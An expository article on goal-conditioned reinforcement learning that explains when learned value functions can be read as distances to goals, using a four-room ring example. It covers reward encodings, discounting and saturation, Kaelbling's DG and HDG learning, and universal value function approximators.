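# Goal-conditioned value functions as learned distances to goals

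## Agents, goals and arrival times

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a maze, a robot's workbench or a video game, and receives a number, called the reward, that depends on how well it does. In the simplest case, the reward defines a single task. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent takes the task as an input. Someone gives it a goal, such as a place in a building or an arrangement of blocks on a table, and it has to achieve that goal. Such an agent usually learns a goal-conditioned value function, written V(s,g), which scores how well placed the agent is in situation s to reach goal g.

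The idea dates back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that keep changing. Kaelbling found that it beat Q-learning, a standard method described below, in a moderately large, partly random artificial environment. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) described a single learned function V(s,g) that gives useful estimates even for goals it was not trained on.

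In ordinary speech, a traveller who is well placed to reach a destination is close to it. Researchers have long used this intuition to treat V(s,g) as a measure of how far g is from s.

### States, actions and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. At each time step, the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state. This move is called a transition. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action.

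A very small example is enough to explain most of the ideas. The states are four rooms, A, B, C and D, arranged in a ring. One-way doors lead from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. In each room, the agent can either "go" through the only door out or "wait" where it is.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "Always go" and "toss a coin at every step and go if it lands heads" are both policies. A goal-conditioned policy also depends on the goal. For example, "go until the room is g, then wait" is one rule that covers all four possible goals.

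The agent prefers some policies to others because of the reward, a number that follows each transition. What counts is the reward over the whole future, which the field calls the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 and normally a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, interpret it as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Discounting gives an agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's (2024) later overview, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

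The value function V(s) of a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in state s and follows that policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows the policy. Q is more convenient for making decisions because the agent can compare the available actions and take the one with the highest value.

### Values for every goal

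An ordinary value function is defined for one reward function, and so for one task. For it to cover many goals, the reward has to depend on the goal. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a negative reward for every transition until it reaches the goal g. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the other common scheme, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before. Under either scheme, V(s,g) is the expected return from state s when the goal is g, and Q(s,a,g) is the expected return when the agent's first action is a. Higher values are better under both schemes, although the values fall in quite different ranges.

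Goals are often states. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-reaching agents, requires the goal to be a full state rather than part of one, such as the agent's position on the floor. A walking robot's goal therefore includes its whole posture as well as its position. This is practical because any state in the data can serve as a goal, and nobody has to write a reward by hand.

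Both reward schemes depend on the arrival time T. Chowdhury and colleagues define T as the first step, counting from 0, at which the agent's state is g, so an agent that starts at its goal has T = 0. If the agent never reaches g, they set T to infinity. When states vary continuously, the agent may never match the goal exactly, so *PathBridger* (2026) counts it as having arrived when it first enters a small region around the goal, and ends the episode there.

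The shortest possible arrival times in the ring are easy to work out by hand. Each row of the table is a starting room and each column is a goal.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A and D are adjacent in the ring, but going from A to D takes three steps and going from D to A takes one. Straight-line distance on the floor plan doesn't capture this difference, and neither does any method that assumes travel takes equally long in both directions. Schaul and colleagues make that assumption only for reversible environments. Travel time in the ring can still be a quasimetric, a looser kind of distance that allows the two directions to differ.

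The action "wait" never shortens a trip, but it lets the agent stay at the goal. This matters because goal-conditioned values can be interpreted in two ways, which *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) describes. In the first, the value is a number of steps to the goal, and the trajectory ends on arrival. In the second, it is a scaled probability of being at the goal at some later time, and the trajectory need not end. An agent that passes through D and carries on reaches D as early as one that stops there, but it spends less time in D afterwards.

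### Chance, and whose travel time it is

The table takes two things for granted. The doors always work, and the agent never dawdles.

Transitions are deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and random (or stochastic) if the next state can vary. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate randomness with an agent that takes action 2 in state 65 twice. The first time, it lands in state 15 with a reward of 7, and the second time, it lands in state 44 with a reward of 5. They treat random transitions as the normal case in their survey, and Park and colleagues argue that practically every real environment is random in this sense, if only because the agent cannot observe everything that matters.

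Suppose that the door from C to D sticks, so that "go" works only half the time. The arrival time from C to D is then 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, 3 with probability one eighth, and so on, with an average of 2. One could say that D is one step from C, since one step may be enough, or two steps, since that is the average. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, list several such candidates for a distance between states, including the expected time to reach the goal and the probability of ever reaching it. They note that in deterministic environments all these notions agree on the minimum time to the goal. With random transitions they can differ, so anyone who refers to "the" distance has to specify which one they mean.

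The other assumption concerns the policy. An optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every state, and its values are the optimal values, V*(s,g) and Q*(s,a,g). Wang and colleagues point out that when a goal-reaching problem penalizes each step, a single goal-conditioned policy is optimal for all pairs of states and goals. In the ring with working doors, the rule "go until the room is g, then wait" is such a policy, and the table lists its arrival times.

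Data often come from a worse policy. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, and its values are called the behaviour values. In the ring, the coin-tossing agent needs two tosses on average to get through each door, so its trip from A to D takes six steps on average instead of three, and its trip from D to A takes two instead of one. Six is the correct average travel time for that agent, but it overstates the distance from A to D. A learner trained only on that agent's data can easily mistake this travel time for the distance.

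### Learning values from experience

If the agent had a complete map with all the probabilities, it could calculate values directly. Usually it has only trajectories, which are records of the states it went through and the actions it took.

Monte Carlo learning needs a complete episode before it can update its estimates, whereas temporal-difference learning can update after every step (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Monte Carlo learning computes the return that followed each state and moves the estimate for that state towards it. Temporal-difference learning uses the fact that the return from a state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, this is called bootstrapping.

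Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning behave very differently on a single trip through the ring. Suppose the agent walks from A through B and C to its goal, D, and estimates the number of steps left from each room, with all estimates starting at 0. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and each update fully replaces the old estimate. Monte Carlo learning goes through the record once and gets 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Temporal-difference learning, going through the record in the same order, gets 1 for all three rooms on the first pass, because each update uses the next room's estimate, which is still 0. The second pass gives 2, 2 and 1, and the third gives 3, 2 and 1. Each pass carries information about the goal one room further back, and Chowdhury and colleagues stress that in a learned function each of these updates also inherits the error of the one before. This hardly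 matters over three rooms, but the longest task in *OGBench*, a maze for a simulated humanoid, takes about 3,000 steps.

Monte Carlo estimates vary a lot from one trajectory to the next when chance plays a part, and they describe the policy that made the trajectories, including its delays. If the agent had waited twice in B, the recorded distance from A to D would be five steps. The plain form of temporal-difference learning above also estimates the values of the policy that produced the data. Q-learning, which Kaelbling used for comparison in 1993, removes this limit by bootstrapping from the best action available in the next state instead of the action the agent took there. Murphy notes that it can therefore learn from data produced by any policy, and that with a separate table entry for every state and action it converges to the optimal values, provided that the agent keeps trying every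 action in every state and the size of the updates shrinks suitably. If a neural network replaces the table, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the estimates can diverge.

In large problems, no table can hold an entry for every pair of camera images. Instead, a neural network computes an embedding of each state and goal, which is a list of numbers much shorter than an image. Training adjusts the embeddings until a simple operation on those of s and g gives a good estimate of V(s,g), often even for a pair that never occurred together in the data. The network that estimates values is called the critic. When there are too many possible actions to compare one by one, a second network learns a policy from the critic's scores.

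The last distinction is where the experience comes from. An agent that learns online, by interaction, can test its own estimates. If it wrongly predicts that a door is a shortcut, it will try the door and find out. An agent that learns offline has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot find out what untried actions would have led to. If nobody in the dataset chose "go" in room D, for example, the agent cannot learn from the data alone that A is one step away. This is especially a problem for methods that look for the best next action, because they may pick one whose estimated value is too high, and no new data will correct the error.

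Much recent work on goal-reaching uses the offline setting. Park and colleagues describe its aim as learning to reach any state from any other in the fewest steps, using trajectories without rewards. They single out one skill this requires, which they call goal stitching. Suppose a dataset contains only two short trips, one from A to C and one from C through D back to A. No recorded trip leads from A to D, but an agent that notices both trips include room C can still work out a route and that it takes three steps.

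### When a value is a distance

The central question is when we can treat V(s,g) as a distance from s to g, and what we lose when we cannot.

With reliable doors and an optimal policy, values in the ring can be read as distances. Each value corresponds to one entry in the table, through a formula that depends on the reward scheme, and a higher value always means a shorter trip. Outside such cases, published results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues prove that when every step has a negative reward, the negated optimal values always form a quasimetric, while those of an arbitrary policy may not. Myers and colleagues hold that arrival times no longer work as a definition of distance when transitions are random. Whether the two claims conflict depends on which policy sets the travel time and how one averages over chance.

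A distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from s to g is never more than the distance from s to any stop w plus the distance from w to g. If an agent's estimates follow this rule and put C two steps from A and D one step from C, they must also put D at most three steps from A, even if the agent has never made that trip. Myers and colleagues argue that an agent whose estimates break the rule loses this ability to find short routes that its data do not contain.

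## How step costs and discounting turn a value into a travel time

If a trip always takes the same number of steps, d, we can calculate d exactly from the value. The formula depends on the reward scheme, and three schemes are common. The formulas below assume that the episode ends on arrival.

### Three encodings of the same trip

The simplest scheme gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step and does not discount, so a trip of d steps has value V = −d. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) took this scheme from Kaelbling's 1993 work. They built a graph whose nodes were states the agent had already visited, used the negated values as edge lengths, and planned routes with a standard shortest-path algorithm.

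Another scheme gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* calls such tasks "goals of achievement". Without discounting, every successful trip would be worth 1, however long it took. A discount factor γ multiplies the reward once per step, so a trip of d steps has value V = γ^d. Taking logarithms gives d = log V / log γ.

The last scheme discounts the step penalty. The penalty is 1 for the first step, γ for the second, γ² for the third, and so on up to γ^(d−1) for the last. If S is the sum of these penalties, subtracting γS from S cancels everything except the first term of S and the last term of γS, which leaves (1 − γ)S = 1 − γ^d. Therefore V = −S = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), and solving for the distance gives d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ.

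These are the values for trips to room D in the ring, with γ = 0.9:

| Starting point | Steps | Undiscounted penalty | Arrival value | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0.81 | −1.9 |
| A | 3 | −3 | 0.729 | −2.71 |
| A, with a door locked | never arrives | −∞ | 0 | −10 |

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies these logarithmic formulas to agents already trained by other methods and plans with the resulting distances. The formulas give exact distances for optimal values in a deterministic environment. For learned values they give only estimates, which may violate the triangle inequality, but the paper finds these estimates reliable for judging whether a nearby state is within reach.

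The choice of scheme often depends on how the critic learns. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) uses rewards of 0 and 1 for methods that train the critic as a classifier, and −1 and 0 for methods that train it by regression. An arrival value suits a classifier because it lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that if γ is interpreted as the probability of surviving another step, the arrival value is the probability of surviving long enough to reach the goal.

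### When trips vary in length

All three values fall as d grows, so in a deterministic environment they rank trips in the same order. If the arrival time T is random, each value is an average over the possible trips, and the three orders can differ.

On any single trip, the discounted penalty is −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is a straight-line function of γ^T. The average of a straight-line function is the same function of the average, so for any policy

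discounted penalty = (arrival value − 1) / (1 − γ).

This holds even if the agent sometimes never arrives, because γ^T is then 0. A policy with a higher arrival value always has a higher discounted penalty (one closer to zero), so the two encodings rank policies alike. The undiscounted penalty depends on the average of T, which no such formula connects to the average of γ^T.

Suppose room A has a side door. Four times out of five it opens straight into D, and the trip takes one step. Otherwise it opens into a long corridor, and the trip takes 12. The average is 3.2 steps, so the ordinary three-step route is better under the undiscounted penalty. With γ = 0.9, however, the side door is better on both discounted measures, with an arrival value of 0.776 against 0.729 and a penalty of −2.24 against −2.71. The ranking changes because discounting gives later steps less weight, which reduces the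 penalty for the long corridor.

Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, interprets discounting as a taste for risk. He shows that maximizing the discounted reward for arrival is equivalent to giving a reward of −1 per step and maximizing a convex exponential function of the total, the kind of function utility theory uses to describe risk-seeking people. In one example, a robot has to build a stack of three coloured blocks. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works, while moving one block onto another takes one minute and fails nine times out of ten. The plan with the lowest average time always takes six minutes. Another plan averages 21 minutes but can finish in three. When his results are converted to a discount factor γ per minute, the six-minute plan is best for γ above about 0.39, and the 21-minute plan is best for γ below about 0.01.

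Those discount factors are far lower than those normally used. In the ring, too, the ordinary route again has the higher value at γ = 0.99, with 0.970 against 0.969. The disagreement matters mainly when the possible arrival times are spread over a range comparable to 1/(1 − γ) steps, or when one policy may never arrive. Koenig gives an example of the second case with γ = 0.5. A gamble that reaches the goal in one step half the time, and otherwise never, scores 0.25 on his measure, while a certain trip of three steps scores 0.125. Without discounting, the gamble's value under a step penalty is minus infinity.

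### Why distant goals blur together

A discounted penalty cannot fall below −1/(1 − γ), nor an arrival value below 0. As trips get longer, their values approach these limits and differ less and less. This effect, called saturation, makes long distances hard to recover from a value that contains any error.

With γ = 0.99, a 10-step trip has an arrival value of 0.904. If the critic's estimate is 0.01 too low, the formula returns 11.1 steps. A 300-step trip has an arrival value of only 0.049, so the same error changes the distance by roughly 20 steps, giving about 323 if the estimate is too low and 281 if it is too high. In general, a small error ε in the arrival value shifts the distance by about ε / (γ^d × |log γ|), using the natural logarithm, and this shift grows exponentially with d. For the 3,000-step maze in *OGBench*, the arrival value would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

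Using the discounted penalty instead does not help by itself. It ranges from 0 to −100 when γ is 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in the arrival value corresponds to an error of 1 in the penalty. The critic's errors matter in proportion to the difference in value between neighbouring states. One step of progress raises the arrival value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.0005 when it is 300 steps away.

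An agent that moves towards higher values depends on those gaps. Optimal values never fall along an optimal route, and *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) tests how well this holds under noise, using expert trajectories of different lengths from a simulated four-legged robot in a large *OGBench* maze. Even a little noise made the values go up and down along the route, so an agent following them would sometimes turn back. The problem got worse with more noise and with longer routes.

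Raising γ spreads out the values of distant goals but compresses those of nearby ones. When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a value error of 0.01 misstates a 300-step distance by about 13 steps instead of 20, but a 10-step distance by about 10 steps instead of one. By the formula above, resolution at distance d is best when the discount horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, is about equal to d, so no single γ is best for both nearby and distant goals.

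*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this trade-off for methods that treat k steps as one. A trip of d steps then counts as d/k, rounded up, but the paper ignores the rounding to get a smooth formula, −(1 − γ^(d/k))/(1 − γ). Suppose the goal is 1,000 steps away, a possible subgoal is 25 steps closer to it, and γ = 0.99. By this formula, the subgoal's value is higher than the current state's by 0.001 if k = 1, by 0.93 if k = 10, and by 0.23 if k = 100. Grouping steps therefore increases the difference in value, but grouping too many reduces it again. With rounding, k = 100 gives both states the same value, because both trips count as ten steps.

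*ChronoSRL* (2026) learns the logarithm directly by training a distance to match −log(γ^τ), where τ is the number of steps that a recorded trip took. This target grows in proportion to τ, so an error of a given size means the same number of steps however far away the goal is. With γ = 0.999, one unit is about 1,000 steps, and an error of 0.01 is about 10 steps. When trip lengths vary, though, the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average, so the result may not match the arrival value. The target also requires a recorded trip, and for pairs of states without one, the method only pushes the distance to be at least about one unit.

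The undiscounted penalty doesn't saturate, but it gives unreachable goals a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. Eysenbach and colleagues tried clipping the values to a fixed range and found the networks hard to train. Instead, they had the network spread probability over a row of bins, one for each number of steps, with a last bin for "this many or more". Each update takes the next state's probabilities and shifts them one bin further along, because the present state is one step further from the goal. The method cannot distinguish between distances beyond the last bin, so it too has a maximum range, but within that range the bins for 9 steps and 90 steps are equally wide.

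### Conventions that change the number

Papers often describe their rewards in a single line, and small differences in that line can change what distance a value encodes.

Formulations differ in whether they count the last step. Koenig gives the reward for the action that reaches the goal, so the value of a trip is γ^(d−1), and A to D is worth 0.81 instead of 0.729. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns −1 to every step except the one that reaches the goal, so the undiscounted value from A to D is −2. Omitting one step hardly matters over 300 steps, but the errors add up when a planner joins many short trips. They can also break the triangle inequality, since A to C then counts as 1 and C to D as 0, while A to D counts as 2.

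Whether the agent can keep collecting reward after arrival matters more. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a reward that the agent can collect only once, because it is closely connected to travel time. If the agent could stay in D and collect 1 at every step, the value from A would be 7.29 with γ = 0.9, and log V / log γ would give a meaningless distance of about −19.

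In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that repeats the same trip, receiving a bonus and jumping back to the start after each arrival. The agent tries to minimize its average cost per step. They prove that its best policy matches the best policy for a single trip only if the bonus lies within a certain range. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and costs 10 in total, another takes 4 steps and costs 12, and the agent could also circle somewhere else forever at a cost of 0.5 per step. For a single trip, the 10-step route is best. For repeated trips, ignoring the jump, circling is better than the 10-step route if the bonus is below 5, and the 4-step route is better if the bonus is above about 13.3, because the agent collects the bonus more often.

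Without discounting, the negated value is the lowest total cost of the trip even when step costs differ, in whatever unit the costs have, such as seconds or energy. With discounting, the best policy may never reach the goal. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5, where the goal is state 5 and each action in state x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to 5 costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 without discounting. Staying at state 0 costs 1 per step forever, which discounting reduces to a total of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so the best policy is to stay, and this remains true up to a γ of about 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that engineers should end the episode at the goal and minimize the real cost, without a discount factor.

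Equal step costs rule this problem out in a deterministic environment, because a trip that ends always has a lower total cost than one that never ends. When costs differ, Koenig's analysis also suggests a way to keep discounting, by cost instead of by step. An action that costs 3 then multiplies the reward for arrival by γ³. The value of a trip becomes γ to the power of its total cost, so the base-γ logarithm of the value recovers that cost. In the six-state example, walking to the goal has a value of γ^15, which is small but greater than the 0 for never arriving.

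The size of a constant step penalty doesn't matter as long as one knows it. With a penalty of −0.1, the undiscounted value from A to D is −0.3, and dividing by −0.1 gives the distance, 3 steps. Adding a constant b to every reward is riskier. If the episode never ends, this raises every value by b/(1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. If the episode ends on arrival, the agent receives b more times on longer trips. For example, adding 2 to a penalty of −1 gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it stays away from the goal, so the best policy in the ring is to wait in A forever.

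### The same best policy can be easy or hard to learn

In a deterministic environment with equal step costs, all three encodings have the same best policy. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the choice of encoding can still greatly affect how long an agent takes to find the goal. Earlier work had concluded that an agent starting with no knowledge might need a number of steps exponential in the number of states, unless researchers added something to the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons proved that changing the rewards or the initial values is enough to avoid this.

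Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. Until it first gets there, it learns nothing, because every update replaces 0 with γ times 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimated value and breaks ties at random, all its moves until then are random. In a row of 21 rooms with the goal in the last one, where each room has one door to the next room and one back to the first, an agent starting in the first room must pick the right door 20 times in a row. This takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

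With a penalty of −1 per step, the estimate for a door drops below 0 as soon as the agent tries it, while untried doors stay at 0. The next time the agent is in that room, it picks an untried door. Koenig shows that the number of steps to the goal then grows at most with the cube of the number of states, with or without discounting. The same bound holds for a reward of 1 on arrival if all the estimates start at 1 instead of 0.

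Koenig converts the estimates of an agent with a reward on arrival into those of an agent with a step penalty, using a logarithmic formula like the ones above. He proves that if the initial estimates match under this formula, and both agents break ties the same way, they take exactly the same actions. With a step penalty, starting the estimates at 0 amounts to assuming that the goal is right next to every state, so each step corrects an optimistic guess. With a reward on arrival, the same starting value amounts to assuming that the goal is infinitely far from everywhere, and a step that doesn't reach it gives no reason to change that. The difficulty therefore depends on the starting values as well as the reward scheme.

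Koenig and Simmons prove in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no other algorithm that starts without knowledge does better than cubic growth in the worst case. Their proof uses an example in which most actions lead back to familiar states. Remembering a map can still help in particular environments. In one of their examples, which has 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to return to unexplored actions needs at most 3,974.

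Reaching the goal once is also much easier than learning the distance from every state. Georgiev and colleagues ran Q-learning 100 times on a deterministic grid maze with equal step costs. An agent that always took the action that looked best found the correct cost from its starting point in 0.17 seconds on average, but never learned the correct costs for the whole maze. An agent that acted at random 90 percent of the time took 0.49 seconds to find the correct starting cost, but learned every other cost correctly in every run. The second agent's values are more useful as distances between arbitrary states.

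Koenig's guarantees for Q-learning apply to deterministic environments. With random transitions, a few unlucky outcomes can push an action's estimate below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may then never try the underestimated one again.

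## Learning travel times to many goals at once

An agent that may be given any goal needs a distance for every pair of states, and learning each one separately would take far too long. DG-learning (Kaelbling, 1993) instead uses every step the agent takes to improve its estimates for all goals. Later methods do the same but replace the table of estimates with a neural network, which can cover far more states but whose outputs are harder to interpret as distances.

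### Counting steps to every goal

DG stands for "distance to goal". The algorithm has no rewards and no discount factor. It estimates DG(s,a,g), the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy with the lowest expected number of steps. If s is already g, the answer is 0. Otherwise, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* defines it recursively:

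DG(s,a,g) = 1 + Σ P(s′|s,a) × min DG(s′,a′,g)

The 1 counts the step the agent is taking. The sum averages over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, and the minimum selects the best action a′ in each. This is the undiscounted step penalty with the sign flipped, so the agent now prefers lower values.

The agent doesn't know the probabilities, so it learns from its own moves. After each move from s to s′, it makes the update

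DG(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) DG(s,a,g) + α (1 + min DG(s′,a′,g))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a new observation moves the old estimate. With α = 1, the observation replaces the estimate, which is fine if the doors always work. If the door from C to D sticks half the time, a smaller α averages over successful and failed attempts, and the estimate settles around the true average of 2 steps.

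A move from A to B is the same event whether the agent was heading for B or for D, so the agent can apply this update to every goal g after each move. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating.

Suppose the agent walks around the ring repeatedly, starting from A. All estimates start at 0, α is 1, and "go" is the only action. The first move, from A to B, sets the estimated distances from A to B, C and D to 1. Only the estimate for B is right, because the agent still estimates that C and D are 0 steps from B. After the fourth move, from D to A, the agent correctly estimates that B is two steps from D, because it learned on the first move that B is one step from A. Each cell below lists the estimated distances to A, B, C and D, in that order.

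| From | After 4 moves | After 8 moves | After 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| D | 1, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |

After ten moves, all 12 distances between different rooms are correct. If the agent had updated only its estimates for goal D, it would have needed nine moves to learn three distances and would have known nothing about the other goals.

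All-goals updating helps the agent when its goal changes, but it doesn't help the agent reach its current goal any faster. It also requires more computation. Choosing an action only requires comparing the available actions, but updating all the goals requires a similar comparison for every state in the environment. The table also needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. With four actions, that makes 40,000 entries for a 10-by-10 grid and 3.24 million for a 30-by-30 grid. When this is too much work, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* suggests updating a random or systematically chosen subset of the goals at each step. Most later methods do something similar.

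Kaelbling conjectured, without proof, that the estimates converge to the true distances under conditions like those for Q-learning. All-goals updating also works with Q-learning, using a separate table of values for each goal. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018) note in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* that the values for every goal then converge to the optimal ones under Q-learning's usual conditions.

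### What the comparison with Q-learning measured

Kaelbling reported that DG-learning with all-goals updating needed about a tenth as much data as conventional Q-learning when goals kept changing. Ashar repeated the comparison in a 1994 master's thesis at Brown University, under Kaelbling's supervision. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that tried to move to an adjacent square reached it with probability 0.2 and otherwise landed on one of that square's four neighbours. Whenever the agent reached its goal, Ashar moved the agent to another square. He measured the average number of goals reached per step over ten runs.

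| Agent | One fixed goal | Changing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.0748 | 0.0053 |
| DG-learning | 0.0718 | 0.0733 |
| Optimal policy | 0.1052 | 0.1042 |

When the goal changed, the DG-learning agent reached a goal about every 14 steps and the Q-learning agent about every 187. With one fixed goal, the difference was not statistically significant, although Kaelbling had described DG-learning as somewhat better there too.

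To let Q-learning handle changing goals, Ashar treated the goal as part of the state. Each move then improved Q-learning's estimates for only one of the 100 goals, while DG-learning improved its estimates for all of them. Q-learning with all-goals updating would presumably have closed most of the large gap between the two methods, so the gap is little evidence about whether counting steps is better than discounting a reward.

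### Fewer distances, through landmarks

Kaelbling developed a hierarchical version, HDG, to avoid needing the full table. It uses some states as landmarks and divides the environment into regions, each containing the states nearest to one landmark. From each state, the agent learns distances only to the other states in its region and to the landmarks of neighbouring regions. Suppose a 10-by-10 grid has 12 landmarks, and each region has about eight squares and five neighbours. The agent then needs about 5,200 of these estimates instead of 40,000, plus a small table of distances between landmarks.

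HDG fills in the small table by adding up the learned distances between neighbouring landmarks along the shortest chain. If the goal is in the agent's own region, the agent heads straight for it. Otherwise it finds the shortest chain from its own landmark to the goal's landmark and heads for the next landmark on it. Kaelbling (1996), in *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, compares this with navigation in a harbour. The agent rarely passes through a landmark, because as soon as it enters a new region it aims for the next one. If a random slip takes it off course, it works out where to head from its new position.

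Adding up the distances along a chain of landmarks gives the length of one possible route, so the total can overstate the shortest distance but never understates it, as long as the individual distances are right. Following landmarks also leads the agent to take some detours. In one of Kaelbling's examples, an agent directly above its goal heads for a landmark in the next region instead of moving down. Later methods that search a graph of learned distances lead to similar detours.

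Kaelbling compared the two algorithms over ten runs of 20,000 steps on a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks. HDG did better early on but was overtaken by DG-learning, though it ran more than three times as fast. Ashar's results depended on grid size. On a 10-by-10 grid with ten randomly placed landmarks, DG-learning was better throughout, at 0.081 goals per step against HDG's 0.061. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 landmarks, HDG was ahead, at 0.025 against 0.019, although DG-learning was catching up by the end of the 30,000 steps.

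Ashar also found that recalculating all the distances between landmarks could use up the time HDG was meant to save. On the larger grid, HDG took about twice as long to run as DG-learning. A version that updated these distances only when the agent crossed between regions took less than a quarter of DG-learning's time and did almost as well as the original HDG.

### One network for all goals

Landmarks make the table smaller, but no table can cover states such as camera images. Schaul and colleagues replaced the table with a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a single network that takes the state and the goal as inputs. They wanted the resources needed to grow more slowly than the number of goals, which is only possible if the network can apply what it learns about one goal to similar ones.

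Schaul and colleagues described each value as a forecast of what happens if the agent does its best to reach a given subgoal, where reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. These are arrival values in the terms used so far, but the paper presented them as a compact way to represent many predictions and did not focus on distance.

The simplest design feeds the state and goal into one network. Schaul and colleagues got better results from two separate networks. One turns the state into an embedding φ(s), which is a list of numbers, and the other turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g). The value is the dot product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

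The networks learned between 10 and 100 times faster when trained in two stages than when trained directly on the values. The first stage started from a table of values already learned for a set of goals, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Matrix factorisation found a short list of numbers for each row and each column, such that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list approximated the value in the table. In the second stage, the networks learned to produce these lists from the features of the states and goals. A final round of training could then adjust everything together. Learning by bootstrapping, without a prepared table, was possible but less stable.

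The main test was whether the network could estimate values for goals it had not trained on. In a maze of four rooms, a network trained on goals in three of them also gave useful values for goals in the fourth. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the goals were pellets and the input was the screen image, the network generalised to pellets outside its training set. When Schaul and colleagues trained a network further on new goals, it learned them much faster than a network starting from scratch.

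### Why a dot product is not a distance

A dot product can reproduce any table of values if the embeddings are long enough. For four rooms, embeddings of four numbers are enough. The goal's embedding has a 1 in the position for that room and 0 everywhere else, and the state's embedding lists its values for all four goals. The same construction works for tables that make no sense as distances, so the dot product does not restrict the learned values to valid distances.

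Shorter embeddings force the network to compromise, and the compromise can break the rules of a distance even if every value is nearly right. The ring with γ = 0.9 shows this. Its table of arrival values needs four numbers per room. If each embedding has only three, the closest fit, measured by squared error, gives these values from A:

| Trip | True steps | True value | Fitted value | Steps implied by the fit |
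|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.44 |
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.53 |
| A to C | 2 | 0.81 | 0.765 | 2.55 |
| A to D | 3 | 0.729 | 0.774 | 2.43 |

No value is off by more than 0.046, but the fit puts A almost half a step from itself and makes D seem closer than C, although the only way to D leads through C. The triangle inequality fails too. By symmetry, the fit also puts C 0.53 steps from B, so going from A to C through B should take 1.07 steps, but the fit gives 2.55. In other cases a dot product may be above 1, which implies a negative number of steps, or below 0, where the logarithm is undefined.

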